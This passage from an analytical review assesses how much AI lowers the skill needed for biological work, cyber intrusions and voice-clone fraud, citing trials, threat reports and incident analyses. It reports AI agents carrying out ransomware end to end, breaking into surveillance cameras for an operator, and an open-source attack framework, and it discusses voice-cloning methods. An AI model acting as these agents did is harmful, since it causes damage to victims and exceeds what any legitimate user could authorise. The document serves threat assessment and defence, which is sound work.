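Biology is a useful comparison because it combines work on a computer with work by hand. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes two early studies in which AI gave little help with planning. In an OpenAI test with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild, non-significant gain in accuracy over the internet alone. In a RAND exercise, AI made no significant difference to how viable people's attack plans were.

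*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with 2025 models. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience did longer tasks, usually one each, with or without AI. They had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. People with AI could consult several models and compare the answers.

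The headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, is a ratio of odds (right answers to wrong ones). Novices with only the internet were about 5% accurate, which means 5 right answers for every 95 wrong ones. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives about 21 right answers for every 95 wrong ones, or 18% accuracy, close to the adjusted figure of just over 17% that the researchers report. Novices with AI therefore gave about three and a half times as many correct answers, but were still wrong most of the time.

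Novices with AI did better than experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. On a test of practical virology problems, novices averaged 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts averaged 22.2%. But the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so this doesn't show that AI makes a novice as good as an expert who also uses it.

AI models working alone often outperform novices who use them. In a molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% alone, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so some who overruled them probably made their answers worse.

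But novices with AI outscored the best model alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, averaging 27.8% to the model's 21.1%. The researchers stopped collecting data for that exam early because a few participants had found some of its questions and answers online.

The only test where AI didn't help was a virus design task, on which people scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect the reason is that they had given everyone the key scientific paper. If so, AI may have helped on the other tests largely by finding the right information. The evidence for this is weak, however, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

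### Biology at the bench

Hong and colleagues tested this in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their 153 participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own supplies from a list that included unsuitable ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus, which together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

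The AI group had newly released models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety filters, which removed much of the obstacle that participants in the RAND trial had faced. All participants took a four-hour course on using AI before the researchers assigned them to groups.

Only 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is too small to mean anything, but with only nine successes in total, the trial could have missed a fairly large benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

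AI did seem to help people get partway through. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached each step, except the final step of the DNA task. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the results, they estimated that AI would multiply the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

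The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants. It was significant among those who attended nearly every session, but that comparison is less reliable because attendance may depend on how well the work is going.

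More than half of the group without AI grew cells with no teacher, which surprised the researchers. They had expected the task to be hard because it requires sterile technique and the ability to tell whether cells look healthy, skills people usually learn from someone more experienced. At least for this routine task, the need for tacit knowledge was a weaker barrier than they had assumed.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video conveys tacit knowledge better than text does. Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

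Heavy users of AI did no better at growing cells than light users. People in the AI group sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture, even though a photo is an obvious way to ask about sick-looking cells. In reflections published by METR (2026), the trial's senior author recalls that the trial's question seemed urgent because, in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A beginner may not know enough to ask such questions or to recognise the right answers.

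A much smaller pilot study suggests a larger benefit. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The work took three days. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

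With numbers this small, chance alone would give the AI group a lead at least that big about one time in four. After a second attempt, four of five had succeeded with AI. The paper's counts show two of five succeeding without it, although its text gives three. Scientists also helped anyone who got stuck, so some successes depended on human advice.

The pilot is more informative about how advice goes wrong. In preliminary sessions, the researchers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. They switched to o1, which avoided this mistake but often gave so much detail that it slowed people down.

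### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the AI conversations and laboratory notebooks of the participants in Hong's trial. It finds a problem other than a lack of hands-on skill, although many people read Hong's result as proof that the need for such skill still protects us. The paper concentrates on the DNA task, which began with a puzzle people could solve entirely on a computer: which of 17 DNA fragments to combine, and how.

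According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 went on to make the correct DNA. Many of the 56 had also requested wrong fragments and used those instead, so clumsy laboratory work may not have been the main obstacle it first seemed to be.

| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
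| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right fragments in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Made the correct DNA | 12 |

Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 who requested materials had had such a plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right fragments may also have been better at the rest of the work. Bad advice was a large part of the problem but not all of it, since 17 of the 29 failed even with a workable plan.

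Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. If they are right, Hong's result is partly out of date, although no one has found a way to teach manual dexterity through chat.

The physical part may also be easier to learn than people assume. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that "tacit knowledge" covers very different abilities. They estimate that a beginner can learn to measure liquids and keep samples sterile in days with supervision or weeks without it. They think learning to run a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years.

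Jia and colleagues base these estimates on their own careers, about 60 years of laboratory work between them, not on an experiment. But the estimates fit the trial's results for growing cells, and they suggest why eight weeks may be a poor test of someone prepared to spend a year. If they are right, the main barrier in the laboratory is judgement about unexpected failures, and a model that troubleshoots well could lower it.

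### What newer models change

Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. In November 2026, Reflection, the company that makes the Beam model, was in the early stages of its own. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a planning exercise, with no laboratory work, in which novices had help from either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection scored the plans against 14 requirements and concluded that neither model gave material uplift. It acknowledges that the sample was small and included one extreme result, so the exercise could have missed a real effect.

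UK AISI has reported more worrying results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus as those using only the internet, a result the institute checked in a real laboratory. It also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that models were more helpful than PhD-level experts for troubleshooting experiments.

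The finding about written procedures doesn't necessarily contradict Hong's result, since writing a procedure is done at a computer. The statement that novices "can succeed" is harder to interpret. More than half of Hong's participants grew cells without AI, so some successes with AI don't show uplift unless we know how often people succeed without it.

Even the best models of autumn 2026 plan laboratory work poorly without supervision. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which tests whether AI can plan work with DNA, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 27% of the tasks that required a complete procedure. With ten attempts at each of the 50 tasks, it solved 36 at least once. A novice would struggle to benefit from the extra attempts because someone has to recognise the good plan among the bad ones. The model rarely lacked basic knowledge, but many of its plans failed on points that an experienced biologist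 routinely checks.

This is compatible with what Rodriguez and colleagues found. A 2026 model may choose the right DNA fragments, a step where many people failed in 2025, and still get another part of the plan wrong. The bottleneck has moved from one part of planning to another, and it is unclear how many novices now reach the hands-on stage with a workable plan.

Robots can also do some of the manual lab work. In a demonstration for *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents in biology, a language model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA, and all three experiments worked. The model's first drafts had errors that kept them from running, but it consistently corrected them after seeing the error message. An operator would still need the robot and the right materials, so access and money become a bigger barrier to this kind of work than dexterity.

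### Why AI helped more at the keyboard

Trials that give novices a chatbot are likely to underestimate what they could do on digital tasks with an agent built on the same model. Each exchange between a person and a chatbot can go wrong, especially if the person doesn't know which details matter. An agent can work on a computer directly, without a person relaying information. The RAND retest and the strong scores of unassisted models in Zhang's study both suggest that removing the person can improve the result.

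Removing the person is much harder in a laboratory. The agent can plan and troubleshoot, but someone has to move the flask and notice that its contents look cloudy. Better models will help with planning long before they replace the person at the bench, unless the operator can afford a robot. Novices therefore still face a barrier in physical work that they no longer face on an unguarded computer.

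The speed of feedback probably also matters. If a command fails on a computer, an agent sees an error message within seconds and can easily try again. In a laboratory, cells may take days to die, and the beginner gets no message explaining why. An agent that is wrong most of the time can still break into an unwatched machine by correcting itself repeatedly, while a beginner in a laboratory may get only a few attempts in a month.

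Fraud falls between these cases. The messages are digital, but the feedback comes from a person who may stop replying without explanation or warn the bank. An agent can't freely retry on the same victim as it can on a practice machine, so the RAND retest is a poor guide to how much skill a scammer still needs.

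## How skilled are the people behind real AI-assisted intrusions?

Researchers can't test criminals in a trial the way they test recruited beginners, so investigators have to infer an attacker's skill from what police find after an arrest, conversations an AI company has stored, or traces on a victim's machines. This evidence over-represents careless people, since careful attackers leave less of it. It also seldom shows what the attacker could have done without AI, so mistakes are especially informative, because they suggest which skills the AI did not supply.

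### Beginners with chatbots

In May 2024, Tokyo police arrested a 25-year-old man from Kawasaki who had no training in computing. He had asked several chatbots for pieces of code and assembled them into ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Police reported no damage from it, and a Tokyo court later gave him a suspended sentence. The chatbots had helped him with one step, writing the code, but nothing in the case suggested that he could have got the program onto a company's computers or collected a ransom.

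Three boys aged 14 to 16, whom Tokyo police arrested in February 2025, got much further. According to the police, they bought stolen passwords, used ChatGPT to improve a program that tried the passwords on the phone company Rakuten Mobile, and resold phone lines opened in other people's names. They completed the crime because they could buy the passwords they needed and find buyers for the phone lines.

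Young attackers are not always unskilled, however. That December, Tokyo police arrested a 17-year-old over an attack on a chain of internet cafés. He had also used ChatGPT, but he had been teaching himself programming since primary school and had won a prize in a security competition.

Anthropic described a more commercial case in its August 2025 threat report. Someone apparently based in Britain was selling ransomware on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200, and Anthropic judged that this person couldn't write or fix the hard parts without its model, Claude. The company could read the seller's requests for help, which are better evidence of skill than finished code.

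In this case AI replaced the programmer in the existing ransomware trade. Customers still had to do everything else, including the break-in and the extortion, and they relied on a seller who couldn't fix a fault without asking Claude.

### Espionage with a custom framework

The people behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 were far more capable. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that the group built software around the coding agent Claude Code that let the agent carry out successive stages of an attack and make decisions along the way. The group got into government and critical infrastructure systems in several countries.

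In its original account, Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude's results sometimes included passwords that didn't work, so someone had to check them.

That level of automation greatly reduced the group's labour, but it does not show that the work needed little skill. Somebody had to design the framework, choose targets worth spying on and recognise false results. The group used 30 of the methods in the ATT&CK catalogue, but dozens of much less dangerous Claude users each used about as many. Guru and colleagues think the group was more dangerous because of how it linked the methods together.

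### Six hundred firewalls

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, an attacker broke into more than 600 Fortinet FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries. Amazon's threat intelligence team investigated, and CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* reports Amazon's view that the attacker was a Russian-speaking individual or small group with limited technical ability and no state resources.

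The attacker used no newly discovered flaws. According to Expert Insights' *AI-Augmented Hacker Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices Across 55 Countries* (2026), the devices had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, and the attacker showed limited ability against better-defended systems.

An unskilled person could probably have broken into one such firewall without AI. Breaking into about 15 a day for more than five weeks takes much more work, because someone has to find the devices, keep track of the results and repair the tools when they fail. AI seems to have supplied much of that labour, along with some of the skill.

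Amazon's chief security officer said the campaign was part of a pattern in which AI lowers the barrier to entry. The case supports this for attackers who don't care whom they hit. Someone willing to target any system on the internet can skip the well-defended ones and still find hundreds of weak ones. The same person would probably fail against a particular company with competent security staff.

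Such cases were still rare, or at least hard to recognise. In early February, while the campaign was under way, the chief scientist of the security company NCC Group said in its *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that its incident responders were seeing "little evidence" of attackers using AI to coordinate and carry out attacks. He predicted that the change would first appear as faster and more competent attackers, and that it might be difficult to spot.

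### The 832 banned accounts

Cases that reach the news may not be typical. Guru and colleagues studied a larger group, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and company investigators had found the accounts. The researchers kept only those with enough detail to match the activity to ATT&CK, so they were not a random sample even of banned accounts.

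Anthropic gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together how threatening the person appears to be, how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and how much damage they did or could have done.

Because these elements are added rather than multiplied, a case can score above zero even when one of them is zero. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1 and all count equally, though Anthropic's real weights may differ. A curious beginner with no bad intentions who accidentally produces a dangerous program might get 0 for threat, 0.9 for the model's contribution and 0.9 for possible damage. The average is 0.6, or 60 out of 100, while multiplying would give zero. Anthropic wanted such cases to stand out so that it could improve its safeguards.

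As Guru and colleagues acknowledge, this means the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The five-step fraud described earlier fails if any one step fails, but an account can get a high score even if its owner could never have completed an attack.

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. If roughly equal numbers of accounts fell in each half, chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large.

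But the people behind the accounts may not have changed much. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. If Anthropic became better at noticing dangerous activity, people it would have missed in spring 2025 would have entered the sample by the following winter. Claude also improved over the year, and a more capable model can contribute more to the same request, which would raise the score directly. And if many accounts scored close to the line between low and medium risk, a small general increase in scores would have moved many of them across it.

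The requests give some support to Anthropic's view that the change was real. People asked for less help building tools and more help working on systems they had apparently already entered. Guru and colleagues report that low- and mid-skilled people increasingly used Claude during live attacks as well as to prepare for them. But the reported changes in particular activities are modest, about 6% to 12%, and the median account used 16 catalogued methods in both halves of the year.

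The study also compared risk with technical skill. Skill is part of the risk score, so the researchers removed it before calculating its correlation with the rest of the score, which was r = 0.28. Squaring that number shows that differences in skill would account for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. Anthropic concludes that the people who get the most help from AI aren't necessarily the most skilled.

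The way accounts entered the sample could have weakened this correlation. If Anthropic tends to notice accounts whose owners are obviously experts or whose requests are obviously dangerous, unskilled people who make harmless-looking requests would be missing from the sample. Most of the unskilled people left would be the dangerous ones, so skill and risk would look less related among banned accounts than they are among everyone who tries to misuse the model. Errors in judging people's skill from summaries of their activity would also lower the correlation.

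The larger problem is that the score mixes the help a person received with the damage that might have followed. Two people could get equally good help from Claude and equally high scores, even though only the more skilled one might be able to use that help against a real company. The weak correlation is good evidence that unskilled people ask for dangerous help and often get it, but much weaker evidence that they succeed.

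Up to March 2026, the people in this sample used Claude mostly for preparation, and most did not rely on it for the later stages of an intrusion. Sixty-nine percent of the 832 accounts used it to develop tools such as malware, while only 54 accounts used it to spread from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Perhaps few of the others got that far, or they did that part themselves, or Anthropic banned them first.

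### An agent carries out a ransomware attack

By the summer, at least one attacker had handed those later stages to an agent. On 1 July 2026, the security company Sysdig published its analysis of a late June attack by this attacker, which it named JadePuffer. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *JadePuffer* (2026), Sysdig considered the attack the first publicly documented ransomware operation in which an AI agent did the work from reconnaissance to destructive encryption. The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026) made the stronger claim in its headline that there was "no human at the keyboard".

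The agent ran more than 600 separate pieces of code. When one failed, it read the error, changed its approach and tried a corrected version 31 seconds later. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Michael Clark of Sysdig said that this kind of repair used to require a skilled human. People who copied code from a chatbot used to get stuck at this point.

Clark was equally clear that a person had been heavily involved. Someone chose the victim, set up the servers and directed the agent at its target. The agent also had help getting into the victim's database. It used an administrator's password that hadn't come from the victim's systems, so someone had probably obtained it in an earlier break-in. The operator may not have needed any skill to get it, since criminals trade in stolen passwords.

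The operator does not seem to have been very good at extortion. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, Scholes (2026) reports that Aaron Walton, of the security company Expel, thought the operator looked "distinctly unskilled". Nobody had kept the keys needed to unlock the files, so the victim couldn't have recovered them by paying.

Walton also said there was no Bitcoin address for the payment, but Expert Insights' *Sysdig Uncovers First Known Agentic AI Run Ransomware Campaign* describes a ransom note with a widely used Bitcoin wallet. If that wallet belonged to somebody else, the attacker couldn't have collected the money by either account.

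The same attack wiped a production database, so it succeeded if the attacker only wanted to cause damage. The ransom note makes that motive less likely. The more natural explanation is that the agent could do the technical work and its operator didn't notice that the ransom scheme made no sense.

Clark's account of the attack doesn't quite support his conclusion that the skill needed for a full ransomware operation had fallen to "whatever it costs to run an agent". Breaking in and destroying data took far less skill than before, but making a victim pay still required someone who understood how ransom payments work. That knowledge is not hard to acquire, and a slightly more attentive operator could have asked the agent to check the plan.

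### What the attackers typed

AI coding tools log what their users ask for, and attackers often forget to delete the logs. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes logs that Biasini's team at Cisco Talos, a security research group, recovered from attackers' own computers. These logs are unusually direct evidence of what the attackers knew and what they left to the AI.

The team found that an operator's existing skill largely determined what AI could do for them. Unskilled people produced malicious programs that technically worked but did little, and they couldn't improve them. Skilled people got sophisticated results from the same kinds of tools. For several operators, the researchers judged skill at programming separately from skill at the rest of the work:

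| Operator | Skill at the operation | Skill at programming | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender of bulk email | Intermediate to advanced | Novice to intermediate | A working platform with constant faults |
| French-speaking password thief | Intermediate | Novice to intermediate | Files from 54 targets, from a list of 9,180 |
| Turkish speaker who mined cryptocurrency on other people's machines | Intermediate | Novice to intermediate | Up to 582 machines connected at once |
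| Portuguese-speaking security tester, possibly working legally in part | Junior to intermediate | Less experienced | About 1.9 million password guesses without a successful login |

These cases repeatedly involve people who could run an operation but couldn't write much software. AI let them act without a programmer. The bulk emailer often gave instructions as short as "u do it" and expected the AI to choose a method, make the changes and test them. Much of the AI's work was then repairing problems its own earlier changes had caused.

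But the emailer knew a lot about email. When the system reported that all 2,050 messages in a batch had arrived, he realised that the number was implausible and told the AI to find the fault. A beginner might have believed it. Being able to recognise a bad result was enough to keep the project going, because the AI could make the repairs he didn't know how to make.

Another operator, apparently a novice hoping to earn rewards for reporting software flaws, had neither. This person asked the model for critical flaws of every kind at once. When the results disappointed, the operator told it to "be creative" without suggesting where to look. Biasini expects such people to produce many low-value reports and to be unable to answer questions about them.

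One case suggests how far an agent can get with little direction. In two very long sessions, an AI assistant took more than 4,200 actions for a Chinese-speaking operator, who mostly supplied goals, login details and the occasional hint. Its first target was easy, and by persisting it obtained recordings from live surveillance cameras that the operator had no right to see. It then tried to take over a server, which was a harder target, and failed despite its persistence.

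Talos had to judge people's skill from logs of sessions in which the AI did much of the work, so some operators may have known more than their prompts showed. In the cryptocurrency case, the recovered conversations don't directly link AI to the mining software. The attacker had AI on their servers but may have built the criminal part without it. The collection also over-represents people who left their logs behind, so it probably misses the most careful experts.

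Talos and Anthropic appear to disagree about how much skill matters, but Anthropic scored how much help people got and how dangerous it could have been, while Talos looked at whether the finished product was any good. An unskilled person can get alarming help and still fail to do much with it, which would explain both findings. Talos's detailed cases are better evidence about the quality of the results, but there are too few to show how often novices succeed.

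### ARTEX and the autumn of 2026

The state-backed group of November 2025 had to build its own framework, but within a year anyone could download one. ARTEX, an open-source agentic framework, works with whichever model the user connects and needs little more than a goal in ordinary language. Its developer, a Chinese security engineer, said it was meant for authorised testing.

*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) dates Artex's release to August 2026. The FBI's alert of 13 November, most of which Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints, dates the release to July and the first known malicious use to August. The developer took the original down on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remained available.

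The FBI lists victims in ten sectors, including finance, government, energy and healthcare. In South Korea, attackers took about 67,000 people's personal information from financial institutions. Another attack went through a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise and led to attempted logins on more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. In some intrusions, the attackers gained privileged access under three hours after choosing a target.

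The alert states that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. This describes what the tool makes possible but doesn't show how many of its users are unskilled, and some certainly aren't. Greig reports that Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to Chinese state-backed hackers, who could have carried it out without a free tool. They may have used ARTEX simply to save time.

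Some of the best evidence about the other users comes from their mistakes. In *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) note that ARTEX's control panel was open to the internet by default, often with its original password, and that many operators never secured it. According to the FBI's alert, researchers had found more than 1,600 open panels by early November.

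An attacker who breaks into other people's systems while leaving their own open probably doesn't understand the tool very well. We can't count the 1,600 open panels as 1,600 such attackers, because some may belong to legitimate testers and one person can run several. The count also omits competent users who closed their panels. The safest inference is that many people used ARTEX without the basic knowledge a professional would have.

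Even when a lack of skill no longer stops operators from breaking in, it may still get them caught. If they carelessly leave a panel open, investigators can get a record of the attack. Wiz reconstructed both sides of one intrusion from an operator's leaked logs.

Attacks with such tools increased quickly. Wiz had linked nine incidents by the end of October, and companies disclosed another twenty in the three weeks or so before 23 November. Requests to Wiz's incident response team tripled. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) described ARTEX as one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks (the bureau uses "super intelligence" here to mean AI).

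The number of attacks can rise without a rise in the number of attackers. McCarthy and Ramati warn against treating ARTEX activity as a single campaign, because many unrelated people use the tool. But they also linked one operator, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November. A few such operators could account for a large share of the incidents. According to the FBI's alert, ARTEX also lets small groups run several campaigns at once, on a scale they couldn't manage before.

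The rise may therefore reflect both new people getting in because less skill is needed and existing criminals doing more because each attack takes fewer hours. The incident counts can't separate these two effects. Greig cites Amazon's account of an operation that used stolen access to AI models to pay for its search for more. Operators who do this need less money as well as less labour.

Publicity can also make the rise look larger than it is. Once a tool is notorious, investigators look for its traces and may blame it for unrelated trouble. November's failures at Microsoft Outlook, JPMorgan Chase and the US air traffic system could easily have been blamed on ARTEX, but an FBI official told ABC News that they did not appear to be connected to it (*Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions*, 2026). Wiz sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest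 in the subject. Still, government agencies in two countries reported the same trend, so it is unlikely to be just marketing or better record-keeping.

The NCSC made more modest claims than the FBI about what the tools can do. It found that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, that the frameworks gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen (NCSC, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026; summarised in Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

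The two agencies can both be right. ARTEX mainly saves time for a typical attacker, who already knows how to exploit a forgotten password or an unprotected service. But it gives someone who has never broken into anything a new ability, even though experts already know about the weaknesses involved.

Old weaknesses are also common. In the RAND retest, an agent quickly solved challenges on unmonitored practice machines, and the autumn attacks suggest that many real systems are not much better protected. The NCSC's finding is encouraging for organisations that do the basics well, but less so for those with a forgotten system on their network, the kind of target that the FBI says ARTEX is good at finding.

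The NCSC points out that the frameworks make enormous numbers of attempts and are easy to detect, and Wiz found that some even label their own activity as a security test. A skilled intruder would be much quieter. But detection protects a company only if someone reacts in time, and the FBI warns that the attacks move too fast for many defenders to coordinate a response. It now advises organisations to cut off suspicious access automatically and let staff review the decision afterwards.

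This advantage may not last. The NCSC expects that future frameworks could be designed with more emphasis on stealth. Until now, avoiding detection inside a network has taken experience that most ARTEX users don't seem to have. They wouldn't need that experience if a skilled developer built stealth into the next version.

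## How much human skill and labour does voice fraud still take?

A fraudster on the phone has to deal with a listener who can ask questions, hang up or call the bank, whereas many of the attackers of autumn 2026 got into systems that nobody was watching. A fraud that uses a familiar voice has five steps, and AI has changed some of them much more than others.

| Step | Around 2018 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
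| Choosing a victim | People find leads and test them by talking to them | Much the same | AI can write the first messages and do the early chatting, but people still pick the targets |
| Obtaining a voice sample | Five seconds in the best research system, tens of minutes in others | Three seconds | Three seconds |
| Making the clone | A research team with a large private data set | A cheap online service | Free software on a laptop or phone |
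| Holding the conversation | A person, in their own voice | A person, with software that can change their voice live | AI can manage simple calls, and people handle the difficult ones |
| Collecting the money | People with bank accounts and ways to move money | The same | Mostly the same |

The table shows what fraudsters could have used, which is often more than they did use. Many phone scams don't need a cloned voice. In the Chinese scam conversations of *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (2026), 5,779 of the scammers' turns are labelled as impersonating an institution and only 205 as impersonating an acquaintance. One long call can contribute many turns, so the ratio of calls may differ, but the gap is very wide. Victims usually don't know the voice of anyone in their bank's fraud department, so a scammer posing as the bank has no particular voice to imitate. Cloning matters when the victim knows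 the voice, as when the scammer pretends to be a child in trouble or a boss who wants an urgent payment.

### Making the clone

Imitating a new speaker used to take tens of minutes of that person's speech, with a transcript. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, cut this to about five seconds without a transcript. Their system, built at Google, used three neural networks. The first extracted the characteristics of a voice from the sample, the second used them to turn text into a kind of map of the sound, and the third turned the map into audio.

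An outsider would have struggled to match it because the first network learned from 36 million voice searches by 18,000 people, which Google kept private. When the researchers used public recordings of 8,400 people instead, listeners' ratings of how closely the clone resembled the real speaker fell from 3.03 to 2.54 out of 5. Two real recordings of the same person scored 4.33, and recordings of two different people of the same sex scored 1.83. Listeners therefore rated Google's best clone about halfway between a stranger and the real person. The researchers concluded that the speech resembled its target, but "not well enough to be confusable with a real speaker".

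Five years later, *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023) introduced VALL-E, which needed a three-second recording, hardly shorter than the sample needed in 2018. The training data changed more. VALL-E learned from 60,000 hours of English speech, while the part of Google's 2018 system that turned text into sound had learned from at most 436 hours.

*VALL-E 2* (2024) describes its system, a successor to VALL-E, as the first of its kind to reach "human parity". King (2026), a professor of speech processing at Edinburgh, rejects this claim in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* because it relies on listeners' scores from many separate tests, which aren't comparable. He also noticed that the original VALL-E's demonstrations failed to reproduce Scottish accents. Three seconds of speech can convey how a voice sounds without conveying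 much about the speaker's accent or other habits of speech.

Price and convenience mattered more to fraudsters than parity. By January 2024, the company ElevenLabs offered instant voice cloning for as little as $5 a month, and a user only had to upload a recording and type the words to be spoken.

Free software spares fraudsters the risk that a paid service will close their account. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a freely licensed model, released in January 2026, that clones a voice from three seconds of speech, works in ten languages and starts speaking within a tenth of a second. In *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (November 2026), Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues presented a model small enough to clone voices in real time on a laptop or smartphone, and they published everything needed to run it.

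Each of these two models was trained on more than five million hours of speech. Developers now do far more of the work, leaving almost none to the user. Lipson described a similar shift with the intrusion toolkits of the 1990s.

However, the developers' own scores exaggerate how good the clones are, so tests with human listeners are a better guide. On an automatic measure of likeness, the new model's clones averaged 81.2 out of 100, while pairs of real recordings of the same person averaged 73.8. A clone can't sound more like a person than that person does, so the measure must be capturing something other than what a relative would hear. Clark and colleagues had also trained the model partly to score well on this measure.

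### Can listeners tell?

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 people's voices with ElevenLabs and played them to 604 listeners in two experiments. In the first, 304 listeners, who weren't told that some of the voices were artificial, heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. They judged a real voice and its clone to be the same person about 80% of the time. They rarely mistook two different people with similar voices for the same person, so they weren't just answering "same" for every pair.

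In the second experiment, 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each was real. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. Guessing would give 50%. The first experiment is closer to fraud because most people who answer the phone aren't listening for a fake. But its listeners were comparing strangers' voices, and a mother knows her son's voice much better. The clips also averaged about five seconds. Listeners in the second experiment did better with longer ones, so a clone might be easier to detect on a long call.

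A larger and more recent test gives similar results for the best clones. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports on an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements about real recordings and the output of 138 speech systems. They recognised 71.2% of the fakes overall, compared with 72.9% in a similar study in 2021, but the overall figure includes many old and unconvincing systems. For commercial services, which fraudsters can choose to use, the figure was 61.3%, almost the same as Barrington and colleagues found.

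Players also became worse at recognising real voices, with accuracy falling from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong see this as a sign of growing distrust, but the two studies used different speech collections, so harder recordings may explain part of the fall. If people have become more suspicious, a fraudster now needs a more convincing story to go with a better voice, and a real relative in trouble may struggle to get help.

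*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller experiment, in which 22 people heard 16 scam-call openings and classified only 37.5% of them correctly. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. This doesn't show that people generally do worse than chance, because the human clips came from two people reading a script with the "ums" already written in, which may have made them sound artificial. The AI voices were also stock ones that didn't imitate anyone.

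If most listeners can't hear the flaws in a voice clone, the fraudster doesn't need a trained ear to check it.

### Talking live in someone else's voice

A recorded message in a cloned voice can't answer questions. To answer them, a human caller can use software that changes their voice during the call, or an AI model can decide what to say and speak.

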